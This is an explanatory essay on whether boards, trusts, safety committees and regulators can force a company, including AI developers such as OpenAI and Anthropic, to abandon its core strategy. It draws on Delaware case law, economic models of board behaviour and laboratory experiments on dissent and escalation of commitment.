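# Can Boards, Trusts and Regulators Halt a Company's Core Strategy? The Evidence, Including from AI Developers

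## Who can stop a company, and what stopping means

Corporate governance is the division of power over a company among those who own it, oversee it and run it. In most large companies, many shareholders own the stock, a board of about ten directors oversees the business, and a chief executive runs it day to day. Shareholders can replace the directors and directors can replace the chief executive, so someone nearly always has the formal power to say no.

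A halt may concern only one drug, one aircraft or one software release. It is much less clear whether anybody can make a company give up its core strategy, meaning the central course on which it has staked its money and identity. The difference matters a good deal for companies that develop AI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has building more capable systems as its core strategy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned that developers lack adequate safeguards to control their most capable systems, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

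### How a company is governed

Shareholders own a company but do not run it, though people might like to think they do, according to Open Casebook, a free online law textbook.

The rules vary from place to place, but Delaware law is the usual reference because so many large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated there. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do. Holders of a majority of the voting shares may remove any director, with or without a reason. The bylaws or the board determine how the company chooses its officers, and in practice the board usually appoints and dismisses the chief executive. *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide from the State of Delaware, lists long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's decisions. So a board has the legal power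 to change a company's core strategy, though some major transactions also need the shareholders' consent.

Shareholders who want to replace a board may have to wait, because a company can split its directors into as many as three classes, with one class up for election each year. Unless the charter (the company's founding document) provides otherwise, shareholders can then remove a director early only for cause, such as misconduct. If a board has three classes of equal size, replacing a majority of it takes two annual elections.

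Owners are also scattered. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts about 44,000 listed companies worldwide, and institutional investors, such as pension funds and asset managers, hold 47% of their total equity (OECD, 2025). An institution with stakes in thousands of companies has little reason to study whether one of them is running a dangerous project.

Boards act by vote. Under Delaware's default rules, a majority of the directors must attend and a majority of those present decides, so three votes can be enough on a board of nine. Directors often have other jobs, and they hand the detailed work to committees of their own members. A Delaware board can let a committee use nearly all of the board's powers, so it could give a safety committee real power to stop a product, or only the right to offer advice. If the committee's power rests on a board resolution, the board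 can later take it back.

The New York Stock Exchange requires most listed companies to have committees for audit, executive pay and nominating directors, but not for safety. It also requires a majority of their directors to be independent, meaning that they are not executives and have no material business tie to the company. For example, a director is not independent if, in the past three years, they worked for the company or received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months, apart from board fees and pensions. Independent directors can own even a large number of shares, because the exchange's concern is independence from management. A director can therefore pass every test and still stand to lose a lot of money if the company drops its main line of business.

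### Founders, trusts and foundations

Everything so far assumes that no single owner dominates. A controlling shareholder is a person or body with enough votes to elect most of the directors. With one vote per share, guaranteed control takes more than half of the stock. Shares with extra votes make it much cheaper. Suppose the founders hold a fraction *f* of all the shares, and each of theirs carries ten votes while everyone else's carries one. Their part of the total vote is

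10*f* / (10*f* + 1 − *f*),

which passes one half as soon as *f* exceeds 1/11. Founders with a little over 9% of the stock can outvote all the other owners together.

Some shares in Meta, the owner of Facebook, carry more votes than others. According to Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement*, the company's executives serve at the discretion of the board. But the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also chairs that board. He holds more than 61% of the voting power, according to a shareholder proposal, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, so the directors who could dismiss him need his votes to keep their seats.

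When SpaceX, the rocket company that bought the AI developer xAI, filed in May 2026 to sell shares to the public, Elon Musk held 85.1% of its votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Holders of the ten-vote shares elect a majority of the board however the other shareholders vote, as Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market*. Only a vote of those same shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, Fortune (2026) reported, so even a unanimous board could not dismiss him as chief executive. Stock exchanges also have looser rules for companies controlled this way. The NYSE does not require a majority of independent directors if one holder or group has over 50% of the votes, and SpaceX plans to run as a "controlled company" under similar rules at Nasdaq, another exchange.

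OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This form lets directors put safety ahead of profit but gives outsiders almost no way to make them do so. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the people who are meant to benefit, and only shareholders can sue over the balance. To sue, they need 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of such directors in July 2026 and dismissed the claims against them. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that boards which act on good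 information and without conflicts of interest should have significant protection. That would protect a board whether it halted a profitable product for safety's sake or weighed the same danger and carried on.

Each company also has a controlling trust or foundation, a body with no private owners that can choose some or all of the company's directors. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled ever since. The Foundation appoints every director of the for-profit company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It held only 26% of the equity when the for-profit took its present form in October 2025. Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets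 it elect and remove directors, and Anthropic reports that the Trust's appointees now form a majority of the board. Delaware law makes such seats fairly secure, because when one class of shares elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause.

Even so, a right to choose directors is secure only if the rules make it hard to change. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. The filing provides for a single special share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), interprets the terms to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

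### The bodies that might call a halt

Several bodies could in principle stop something at a company, and their tools differ a lot.

| Body | Main tool | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Full board | A majority vote to cancel a project, dismiss the chief executive or adopt a new strategy | Whoever elects the directors can replace them; a founder's special rights may rule out dismissal |
| Safety committee | Whatever power the board or charter gives it, from advice to a veto over a release | Often reaches single products only |
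| Owners, including a controlling trust or foundation | Votes to elect and remove directors | Cannot normally give managers orders |
| Independent review body (a panel outside management that examines a product, trial or plant) | An opinion, or a decision on whether the work may go on | Sees only what comes before it |
| Regulator | Licences, recalls, fines and orders to stop | Needs a law that covers the danger |

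The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board is an unusually strong safety committee. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, says the nonprofit can use the committee to halt the release of a model. Regulators can reach products already in use, as aviation authorities did when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, but Boeing continued to make airliners. Of the tools in the table, only a vote of the full board can directly set a new core strategy. Owners can do so indirectly by electing a board that wants one. A regulator can forbid a whole line of business, but it does not normally choose what the company does instead.

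### Four acts that go by the name of stopping

Suppose a ferry company has borrowed heavily to run the world's fastest boats, and its engineers find that the hulls crack at high speed.

A company that sells fast boats could keep its newest boat in port until its engineers have fixed it. This delays a product and loses the company some revenue, but it doesn't change the company's strategy. The delay may even help the strategy, since a sinking would ruin the market for fast boats.

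A boat company could stop developing faster hulls. This is a bigger step than holding back its next boat because it also cuts off later ones, but the boats already in service keep sailing and the design office can reopen later. OpenAI took both steps in September 2026, when it paused the training of its most advanced models and held back one model about a week later.

The board could also replace the chief executive. This gets the most press coverage but may change the company least. The successor inherits the same loans, the same shipyard contracts and a staff who joined to build fast boats. The successor may well have got the job by promising to build them better.

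The company could also sell the fast boats and go back to carrying freight slowly. Of these options, only this one changes its core strategy. Lenders who were counting on fast ferries would object, many engineers would have no work, and shareholders who bought in for the growth would want their money back.

Evidence that a body can take one action is easily mistaken for evidence that it can take another. For example, a committee that has delayed five launches has shown that it can delay launches, but we learn little from this about whether it could take the company out of the business.

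### Forced and voluntary halts

A halt is forced when someone other than management, such as a board, committee, owner or regulator, imposes it, and voluntary when management itself decides to stop. Suppose a ferry company's chief executive wants to sail on Monday. If the safety committee votes to keep the boat in port, the halt is forced. If the chief executive reads the engineers' report on Sunday night and cancels the sailing before the committee meets, the halt is voluntary. Passengers cannot tell the difference, but only the committee's vote is direct evidence that formal power over a company works.

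Forced and voluntary halts are harder to tell apart when managers act because they fear an order. If a chief executive cancels a project because a safety inspector is due, the halt is still voluntary by this definition, but it might not have happened without the inspector. A count of forced halts will therefore understate what boards and regulators achieve. Crediting them with every voluntary halt would be a worse mistake, since managers also stop projects because the product doesn't work or the money has run out. Usually only internal documents or later testimony can show why managers stopped.

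### Four conditions for a halt that holds

A board, regulator or other body can stop a company against its managers' wishes only if four conditions hold. These conditions are the test for every real case.

A body with the power to stop a company must learn of the danger before it can act. Directors get most of their information from the managers whose plans they are judging. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports, although the State of Delaware says they should read these reports critically. Independence can make it harder to learn of a danger, because a director with no ties to management may also have no friend in the engineering department who would mention a problem.

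To stop a company from doing something, a person or body must have authority over that act. The power to hold back a release does not include the power to stop research, and owners who can replace directors only once a year cannot stop a launch planned for next week.

A body with the authority to stop a company must also be willing to use it, which is the hardest condition to check from outside. If a committee has never used its veto, it may never have faced a serious danger, or it may have faced one and been afraid to act. Its members may be reluctant because they own shares, admire the founder, or doubt their own understanding of the technical evidence.

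To stop a company, a board, trust or regulator must also be able to make its decision last. Owners can elect new directors, staff can threaten to leave, and managers can revive a cancelled project under a new name. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he returned within a week.

A body can look fairly strong on each of the four conditions and still rarely succeed. If each condition held 70% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold at once only about 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Real cases won't match this calculation because the conditions affect one another. For example, directors who expect the controlling shareholder to reverse a halt and remove them for it have less reason to order one, and managers who know this have less reason to worry about what the directors find out.

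## What company law requires and what economic models predict

A Delaware board can abandon a company's core strategy, but the law almost never requires it to. Judges leave business decisions to directors. They intervene mainly when directors have a conflict of interest, know that the company is breaking the law, or have made no real effort to find out whether it is. Directors therefore have wide and roughly equal freedom to stop or continue a dangerous strategy. Economic models give several reasons to expect that they will often do nothing.

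### The business judgment rule

Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors informed themselves before a decision, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Shareholders who sue must overturn that presumption. They can do so by showing that the directors stood to gain personally or were grossly negligent in how they reached the decision, for instance by ignoring important information that was easy to get. William Allen, chief judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, wrote in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) that even a "stupid" or "egregious" decision gives no ground for liability if the directors followed a rational process or were trying in good faith to help the company.

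A later chief judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, William Chandler, explained the reasons at length in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009). Companies earn returns by taking risks, and a sound decision can still end in a huge loss. If a hundred boards each approve a venture with a 5% chance of ruin, about five of the companies will collapse, and only those five boards are likely to end up in court, although all hundred made the same choice. A judge who knows about the collapse will tend to think that anyone could have foreseen it.

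Shareholders face two more obstacles. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and Citigroup's charter did so. The legal claim belongs to the company, so shareholders must first ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. A board doesn't lose its authority over the lawsuit merely because the directors would be suing themselves.

The same rule protects a board that stops something. In April 2026, in *DSM HoldCo v. Demoulas*, the Court of Chancery upheld the dismissal of a long-serving and very successful chief executive. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the court emphasised that directors may act on credible risks without waiting for the harm to happen. Delaware's judges are therefore unlikely to overrule a board that removes a chief executive over a credible risk, even if profits are excellent.

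Judges stop deferring to directors when they suspect them of serving someone other than the company. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* describes how Cloudflare, an internet services company, planned a new share structure to preserve the voting control of its co-founders, Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn. A Delaware court blocked the plan because shareholders had a reasonable chance of proving that a special committee of the board had acted to appease the founders.

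### The duty of oversight

Judges are less lenient with directors who make no attempt to monitor their company, though they took decades to reach that position. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run a "corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing. Allen revisited that position in 1996, in a case brought by shareholders of Caremark, a health-care company. They alleged that its directors should have known that employees were breaking a federal law against paying for patient referrals. Allen concluded that directors could be liable for failing to monitor the company, but only for a "sustained or systematic failure", such as making no attempt to set up a reasonable reporting system. He called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

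The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Shareholders had sued fifteen present and former directors of a bank over employees' violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, a law against money laundering. Under the court's test, directors are liable if they "utterly failed" to put in place any reporting system or controls, or if they had a system and consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, they must have known that they were not doing their job. The court classed this as disloyalty, so a charter clause that shields directors from liability for carelessness does not protect them. The shareholders lost, and the court recognised that a board can oversee a company in good faith and still fail to prevent crimes, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb noted in *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* (2006).

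*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened the duty. In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries carried the bacterium listeria. The CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Listeriosis Linked to Blue Bell Creameries Products* reported that ten people in four states fell ill. All ten went to hospital, and three died. Blue Bell recalled every product, stopped production at all its plants and laid off over a third of its workers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors of Food*.

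A shareholder sued Blue Bell's directors. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court reinstated it. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). The directors replied that Blue Bell had sanitation manuals and outside audits, and that managers reported to the board on operations, according to Midpage's case summary, *Marchand II v. Barnhill*. But these were management's systems, and the court wanted to see some effort by the board itself to monitor food safety, which was "mission critical" for an ice cream company.

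The case was the first oversight claim to go to trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026). A Blue Bell executive testified that the company found possible listeria in 2011 and that the chief executive at the time stopped further testing and sold the ice cream (Bloomberg Law, *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing*). Paul Kruse, the former chief executive, testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports and that the board met monthly (Bloomberg Law, *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices*, 2026). The trial ended in late March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable, even though their testimony about the reporting system had drawn some skepticism from the court.

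Other oversight claims have survived motions to dismiss since 2019, including a suit over Boeing's 737 MAX and one about the drug maker Teligent, which Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) discusses. Shareholders can then demand documents and question directors, and companies often settle at that point, but the ruling does not stop the company from doing anything. Nearly eleven years passed between Blue Bell's recall and the trial, so a lawsuit like this may frighten other boards into watching for contamination, but it could not have kept Blue Bell's ice cream off the shelves.

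### Citigroup and bad business bets

Citigroup lost $9.83 billion in the last quarter of 2007 after building up about $55 billion of exposure to subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit. Shareholders argued that the directors had breached their duty of oversight by ignoring years of warnings, including the failure of several mortgage lenders and a newspaper column by the economist Paul Krugman about a housing bubble.

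Chandler dismissed the oversight claims. Citigroup had a risk committee that met eleven times in 2006 and twelve times in 2007, so the board did have an oversight system. The warnings came mostly from public documents about the market, and none pointed to misconduct inside the bank. He held that watching for fraud and crime is "fundamentally different" from watching for business risk, because banks take risks as part of their business. He asked why, if directors were liable for failing to foresee a crash, they should not also be liable for failing to profit from it. He allowed only one claim to proceed, over the multimillion-dollar exit package for the departing chief executive, Charles Prince.

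In its commentary *In re Citigroup* (2009), Richards, Layton & Finger, a law firm that had defended Citigroup, read the decision as the first to recognise a duty to oversee business risk. But the firm thought the duty almost impossible to enforce.

Listeria was a business risk for Blue Bell too, and mortgage losses were surely mission critical for Citigroup. The two cases differ mainly because selling contaminated food is illegal. Blue Bell pleaded guilty to two misdemeanours and a court ordered it to pay $17.25 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Blue Bell Creameries Ordered To Pay $17.25 Million In Criminal Penalties*. Delaware directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, even if doing so is profitable. If a company's core strategy is dangerous but legal, a judge will probably treat it as a business risk, as Chandler treated subprime mortgages. The duty of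 oversight therefore depends heavily on legislators having acted first, which weakens it as a restraint on AI developers. Even at Blue Bell, the duty required the board to learn about listeria, not to take the company out of the ice cream business.

### What directors of a public benefit corporation owe

Directors of a public benefit corporation owe these ordinary duties on top of their duty to balance profit against other interests. The Delaware Code makes the balancing duty easy to satisfy. A decision meets it if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless the decision was so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Owning shares in the company is not by itself a conflict. A director without a conflict who gets the balance wrong has not acted in bad faith, unless the charter provides otherwise. The charter can therefore set stricter terms,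 and OpenAI's requires directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety.

Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and the stake they need can shrink when a company lists its shares. At a private company worth $500 billion, a group of shareholders needs 2% of the stock, worth $10 billion, to bring a case. Once the company is listed, they need only $2 million, or 0.0004% of the stock. Selling shares to the public would let far more people sue Anthropic or OpenAI, though they would have to prove just as much. They could draw on the report that the company must give its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public purpose.

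### Why a successful chief executive gets a weaker board

Economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach offered an explanation for weak boards in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998). In their model, nobody knows at first how able the chief executive is, but the company's results give everyone some evidence. The board and the chief executive then bargain over pay and over who will fill the empty board seats. Afterwards, the directors decide how much effort to put into investigating the chief executive, and they hire a successor if what they learn suggests a successor would be better. The more independent the directors are, the harder they investigate.

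A chief executive with good results is hard to replace and so has a lot of bargaining power. Chief executives in this position use some of that power to get friendlier directors, because they want job security. After poor results, the board is in the stronger position and tends to add independent members. In the model, a board can grow weaker over a successful chief executive's tenure even if nobody is corrupt or lazy.

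Success also gives a board less reason to investigate its chief executive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successor would be worth 50 to the company, and the present chief executive is equally likely to be worth 90 or 30. If the board doesn't investigate, it keeps the chief executive and expects 60. If it does, it keeps one worth 90 and replaces one worth 30, for an average of 70, so investigating is worth 10. If good results then raise the possible values to 110 and 70, the board would keep the chief executive either way, and investigating is worth nothing. If a strategy makes money for ten years before its dangers appear, the board may well have stopped investigating by then.

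### Why directors who disagree stay silent

Vincent Warther's *Board Effectiveness and Board Dissent* (1998) models a board whose directors each form a private view of management and then vote. If the directors who oppose management lose, management can push them off the board, so a director with doubts has to guess what colleagues think before saying anything. Directors keep mild doubts to themselves and speak up only when the evidence is so bad that they expect others to have drawn the same conclusion, and until then the votes look unanimous.

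Here is an illustration with made-up values. A director gains 4 if the board stops a bad strategy and loses a seat worth 10 if the dissent fails. Staying silent counts as zero. If *p* is the chance that enough colleagues will join in, speaking up is worth on average

4*p* − 10(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only when *p* exceeds 10/14, or about 71%. At 60% the director can expect to lose 1.6 by speaking and keeps quiet.

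If a board has nine such directors, and each privately thinks the strategy is bad but puts the chance of support at 60%, nobody speaks. The strategy continues with the board's apparent backing, although every director opposes it. Each may even take the silence as a sign that the others are happy with the strategy.

For a gain of *G* and a loss of *L*, the director needs a chance of support above *L*/(*G* + *L*). Rules that shrink the loss can change the answer a lot:

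| Voting rule (invented values, gain of 4) | Expected loss if dissent fails | Chance of support needed |
|---|---|---|
| Open vote, seat at risk | 10 | 71% |
| Protected seat, but lost goodwill worth 3 | 3 | 43% |
| Secret ballot, with a one-in-five chance that management works out who dissented | 2 | 33% |
| Secret ballot and protected seat | 0.6 | 13% |

A secret ballot hides how directors vote, but a director who has seen alarming test results still needs to tell the others about them openly. On a small board, it is also easy to guess who voted no. Protected seats make it safer to speak up, but directors still depend on whoever decides if they get another term. Directors elected by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, have less reason to fear the managers but more reason to care what the trustees think.

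Neither reform helps if the director gains nothing from stopping the strategy. The directors in Warther's model want to get rid of bad management, but a strategy can be excellent for shareholders and dangerous for everyone else. A director with a large shareholding would then lose money by stopping it. *G* would be negative, and the director would have no selfish reason to vote for a halt, even in a perfectly secret ballot.

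### Why a strict board may hear less

Directors both advise and supervise the chief executive, and *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, 2007) shows how these two jobs can conflict. In its model, the chief executive has private information about a project and would like to run it somewhat differently from how shareholders would. Sharing the information brings better advice, but it also helps the board see when to overrule the chief executive, which an independent board is more willing to do.

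Suppose a chief executive gains 3 from good advice and loses 10 from being overruled. If telling a friendly board the truth raises the chance of being overruled by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is 1, which is less than the gain from advice, so the chief executive is honest. If telling a strict board the truth raises the chance by 50 points, the expected loss is 5, so the chief executive says as little as possible. The strict board is then willing to intervene but has little information to act on. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can sometimes do better with a friendlier board, so more independent directors are not always the solution.

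One solution is to give the chief executive less choice about what the board hears. The reporting system that the judges looked for at Blue Bell could partly do this, particularly if safety staff report directly to the board. It would work less well if a chief executive could stop the tests, as the executive at the Blue Bell trial described, because there would be no results to report.

How common any of this is remains an open question. The three models can all be internally correct without describing most boards, and nobody has measured the 4 and the 10 for an actual director. A 9–0 vote for the chief executive's plan could come from nine frightened directors, nine who had heard only the good news, or nine who had read everything and liked the plan.

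## Laboratory experiments on dissent and on persisting with failing plans

In a laboratory, researchers can choose what each person knows and earns, so it is easier to tell why a board votes for a plan. Psychologists have studied people who keep funding a plan because they chose it themselves, and economists have set up small boards whose best-informed members profit from voting for the plan.

### Staw's experiment and its replications

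Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a failing course because one has already invested in it. The psychologist Barry Staw published the classic experiment, which used 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois, in 1976. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues describe his procedure and repeat it with new participants in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025).

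Participants made financial decisions for an invented company. Some began by giving $10 million to either its consumer division or its industrial division. Others learned that another financial officer had already made this choice. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division either returned to profit or declined further while the other one improved. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions. The amount they gave to the division chosen first measured their commitment to it.

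Staw's students gave especially large sums to a failing division if they had picked it themselves. Responsibility for the first choice had an effect of 0.49 standard deviations and bad results an effect of 0.55, both medium-sized by psychologists' standards. Staw attributed this to self-justification, since cutting the money would have meant admitting a mistake.

Dhanda and colleagues recruited 400 people through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and registered their plan before collecting data. On average, participants gave these amounts to the division chosen at the start:

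| Results of the chosen division | Participant had chosen it | Someone else had chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $11.49 million | $9.02 million |
| Bad | $8.41 million | $6.99 million |

After failure, people who had made the first choice gave the division $1.42 million more than people who hadn't, a difference of about 20%, or roughly 0.29 standard deviations. But both groups gave the failing division less than half of the $20 million, and less than they gave a successful one. Bad results made these participants more cautious, whereas they had made Staw's students more committed.

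Self-justification also doesn't easily explain the top row. Responsibility made a bigger difference after success ($2.47 million) than after failure, although someone whose division has done well has nothing to justify. Perhaps people who picked a division had reasons for liking it and still believed them five years later in the scenario. Dhanda and colleagues count the result as partial support for Staw. They also failed to reproduce a 2007 experiment in which personal responsibility and the possibility of regret had increased escalation.

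Two other studies found no escalation. In Białek and colleagues' *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), the 365 participants put more money into the more promising projects. Singer and Singer's *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (1986) tested only the condition in which Staw's effect should be strongest, where participants had chosen the failing division themselves. Participants with some personality types cut its funding, and the others split the money about evenly.

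Responsibility is only one possible cause. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviewed more than 35 years of research on the many factors that might lead people to escalate. Sunk costs, meaning money already spent, have better support as a cause than responsibility does. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* pooled 20 experiments and found a large effect that was stronger for information technology projects.

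If people escalate because they made the original decision, a company can hand the next decision to somebody else. That won't help if they escalate because of the money already spent, since the new person will know about it too. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt tested in 2022 whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, and FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the outcome as mixed. Having someone new judge whether to continue is inexpensive and probably helps a little, but in the 2025 replication, people with no part in the first choice still gave about a third of the new money to the failing division.

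### Boards of insiders and outsiders

Staw's participants decided for themselves whether to abandon a plan. Gillette, Noe and Rebello (2003), in *Corporate Board Composition, Protocols, and Voting Behavior*, studied a situation closer to a forced halt, in which outsiders try to stop insiders who want to go ahead.

The experimenters put finance and business students into boards of seven, usually with three insiders and four outsiders. In each of ten rounds, the insiders watched someone draw a chip from a bucket holding 50 white chips, for good projects, and 50 red ones, for bad. They then returned to the group and could say whatever they liked about the draw, after which everyone voted in private. An insider earned at least 90 cents if the board approved the project and at most 60 cents if it didn't, whatever the colour of the chip. Outsiders gained from approving good projects and lost from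 approving bad ones. They would earn more by rejecting every project than by approving every project, so without believable information their best vote was no.

In a follow-up, Gillette, Noe and Rebello, in *Board Structures Around the World* (2008), tripled the insiders' pay and varied the make-up of the board. The errors in both experiments were as follows:

| Experiment and board | Bad projects approved | Good projects rejected |
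|---|---|---|
| 2003: seven insiders, new groups each round | 12 of 12 | 1 of 18 |
| 2003: four outsiders and three insiders, new groups each round | 0 of 20 | 0 of 30 |
| 2003: four outsiders and three insiders, same group throughout | 2 of 32 | 5 of 18 |
| 2003: the same fixed group, with no talking allowed | 4 of 14 | 7 of 16 |
| 2008: four insiders and three outsiders, new groups each round | 23 of 28 | 0 of 32 |

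In 2008, boards with four outsiders and three insiders made the right decision 93% of the time, against 62% for boards with three outsiders and four insiders. A larger outsider majority added little, since boards with six outsiders and one insider did about as well as those with four outsiders.

Game theory predicted that insiders who could coordinate would all recommend every project, and that the outsiders would anticipate this and block everything. Instead, the insiders on outsider-controlled boards mostly told the truth. Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards suggests that managers tell a strict board less, but in these experiments insiders told strict boards more, probably because an insider who lost the outsiders' trust could get nothing approved. For example, in one of the fixed groups in 2003, the insiders talked the outsiders into approving a bad project, and soon afterwards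 the outsiders rejected good ones.

That incentive is weaker when the plan is already running. The laboratory boards had to approve each project before it could start, so silence meant rejection. A company's core strategy usually continues until somebody stops it, so managers can carry on without telling the board anything. A company could recreate the laboratory rule by making its strategy lapse unless the board renews it, for example every two years. No experiment here tested a renewal rule, but it would give managers a reason to persuade the outsiders.

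Gillette and colleagues also tested a two-tiered board, as in Germany, where managers sit on one board and outsiders on another. Four insiders voted first. If they approved a project, three outsiders questioned one of the insiders and could then veto the project. These boards decided correctly 80% of the time. They blocked bad projects almost as well as the boards with an outsider majority, but they rejected good projects more often than any of the single boards did. A separate safety committee with a veto has much the same structure. Shareholders may object to losing good projects this way, while people who worry about a disaster might accept it.

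Even the best of these results depends on generous assumptions. The outsiders earned more when they stopped a bad project, and nobody could dismiss them afterwards or reverse their vote. The experiment therefore tests whether outsiders can learn of a danger, but assumes they have the authority and the will to act on it.

The experiments also provide little evidence about fear of dissenting. In the 2003 study, insiders risked a fine if they disagreed with one another or with the board's decision, and Gillette and colleagues found that the fine had little effect. But the fine was 35 cents, and insiders had a one-in-five chance of paying it, so dissent cost an average of seven cents. Directors in Warther's model risk much more, because they could lose their seats if they speak up.

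### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Many boards try to make disagreement safer by appointing a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the plan whatever they think of it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that this works as well as real disagreement and compared the two using identical arguments.

In the experiment, as described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments that seemed to come from other people but were pre-written by the researchers. Two of these people shared the participant's preference for a low award. In some groups another person, B, argued for a high one. Participants learned either that B believed this or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. They then wrote down their thoughts about the case.

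The devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of further support for the view they already held. Studying people's thoughts can't show whether the final decision improves, so Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the number and quality of solutions people produced. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned argument, one known to disagree with it, and one whose real opinion nobody knew. Sincere dissent did better than all three. It is surprising that it did better than the advocate who agreed with the assigned argument, since that person differed from the sincere dissenter only in having been told to argue it.

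Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people think harder when someone sincerely disagrees, and that it is hard to argue properly with a person who is pretending. She adds that a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees others to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong. If several directors have unspoken doubts, one director's honest objection could therefore be useful beyond its content, because the others would learn that they have at least one ally.

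Devil's advocates still have some uses. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some groups had a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, which sets a plan against a rival plan built on opposing assumptions. The devil's advocate groups worked out better assumptions but took longer to produce a plan. The study compared two artificial forms of dissent, so it doesn't conflict with Nemeth's results. A board that agrees on everything may well gain from appointing a critic to examine its assumptions. If a member already has doubts, the board would probably do better to ask that member to speak first.

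A company that took all these experiments at face value would give outsiders a majority, let them question the managers before voting, and include people who had opposed the strategy or joined after its launch. The case for an outsider majority is the strongest, because the differences were so large. The case for newcomers is weaker, because researchers have had trouble reproducing Staw's result.

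### Students, small stakes and careers

Most participants were students, and very little was at stake. In the 2003 board experiment, insiders earned about $8 to $10 on average for ten rounds. Gillette and colleagues defend the use of students by citing market experiments in which professionals behaved much like students, and evidence that larger payments do not dramatically change behaviour in simple games. This defence is reasonable for the voting results but less convincing for the fear of losing a job, which ten rounds with strangers can't reproduce however much participants are paid.

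Persisting may also help a manager's career. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments with 3,888 people and found that others place more trust in decision makers who escalate their commitment. A chief executive who abandons a failing strategy could therefore lose the confidence of staff and investors even if the decision is right. Staw's participants had no colleagues to disappoint, so his design may understate how hard it is for a real manager to stop.

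In two experiments with innovation managers, who decide on new products for a living, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that having persisted with a failing project affected later escalation differently from having dropped a promising one. A board that once cancelled a product that would have sold well will remember it for years, but undergraduates making decisions about an invented company have no such history.

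The decisions were also small. Participants moved money between two divisions or voted on one project at a time, and the imaginary company survived either way. None of them had to vote on closing the business that funded the rest of the company.

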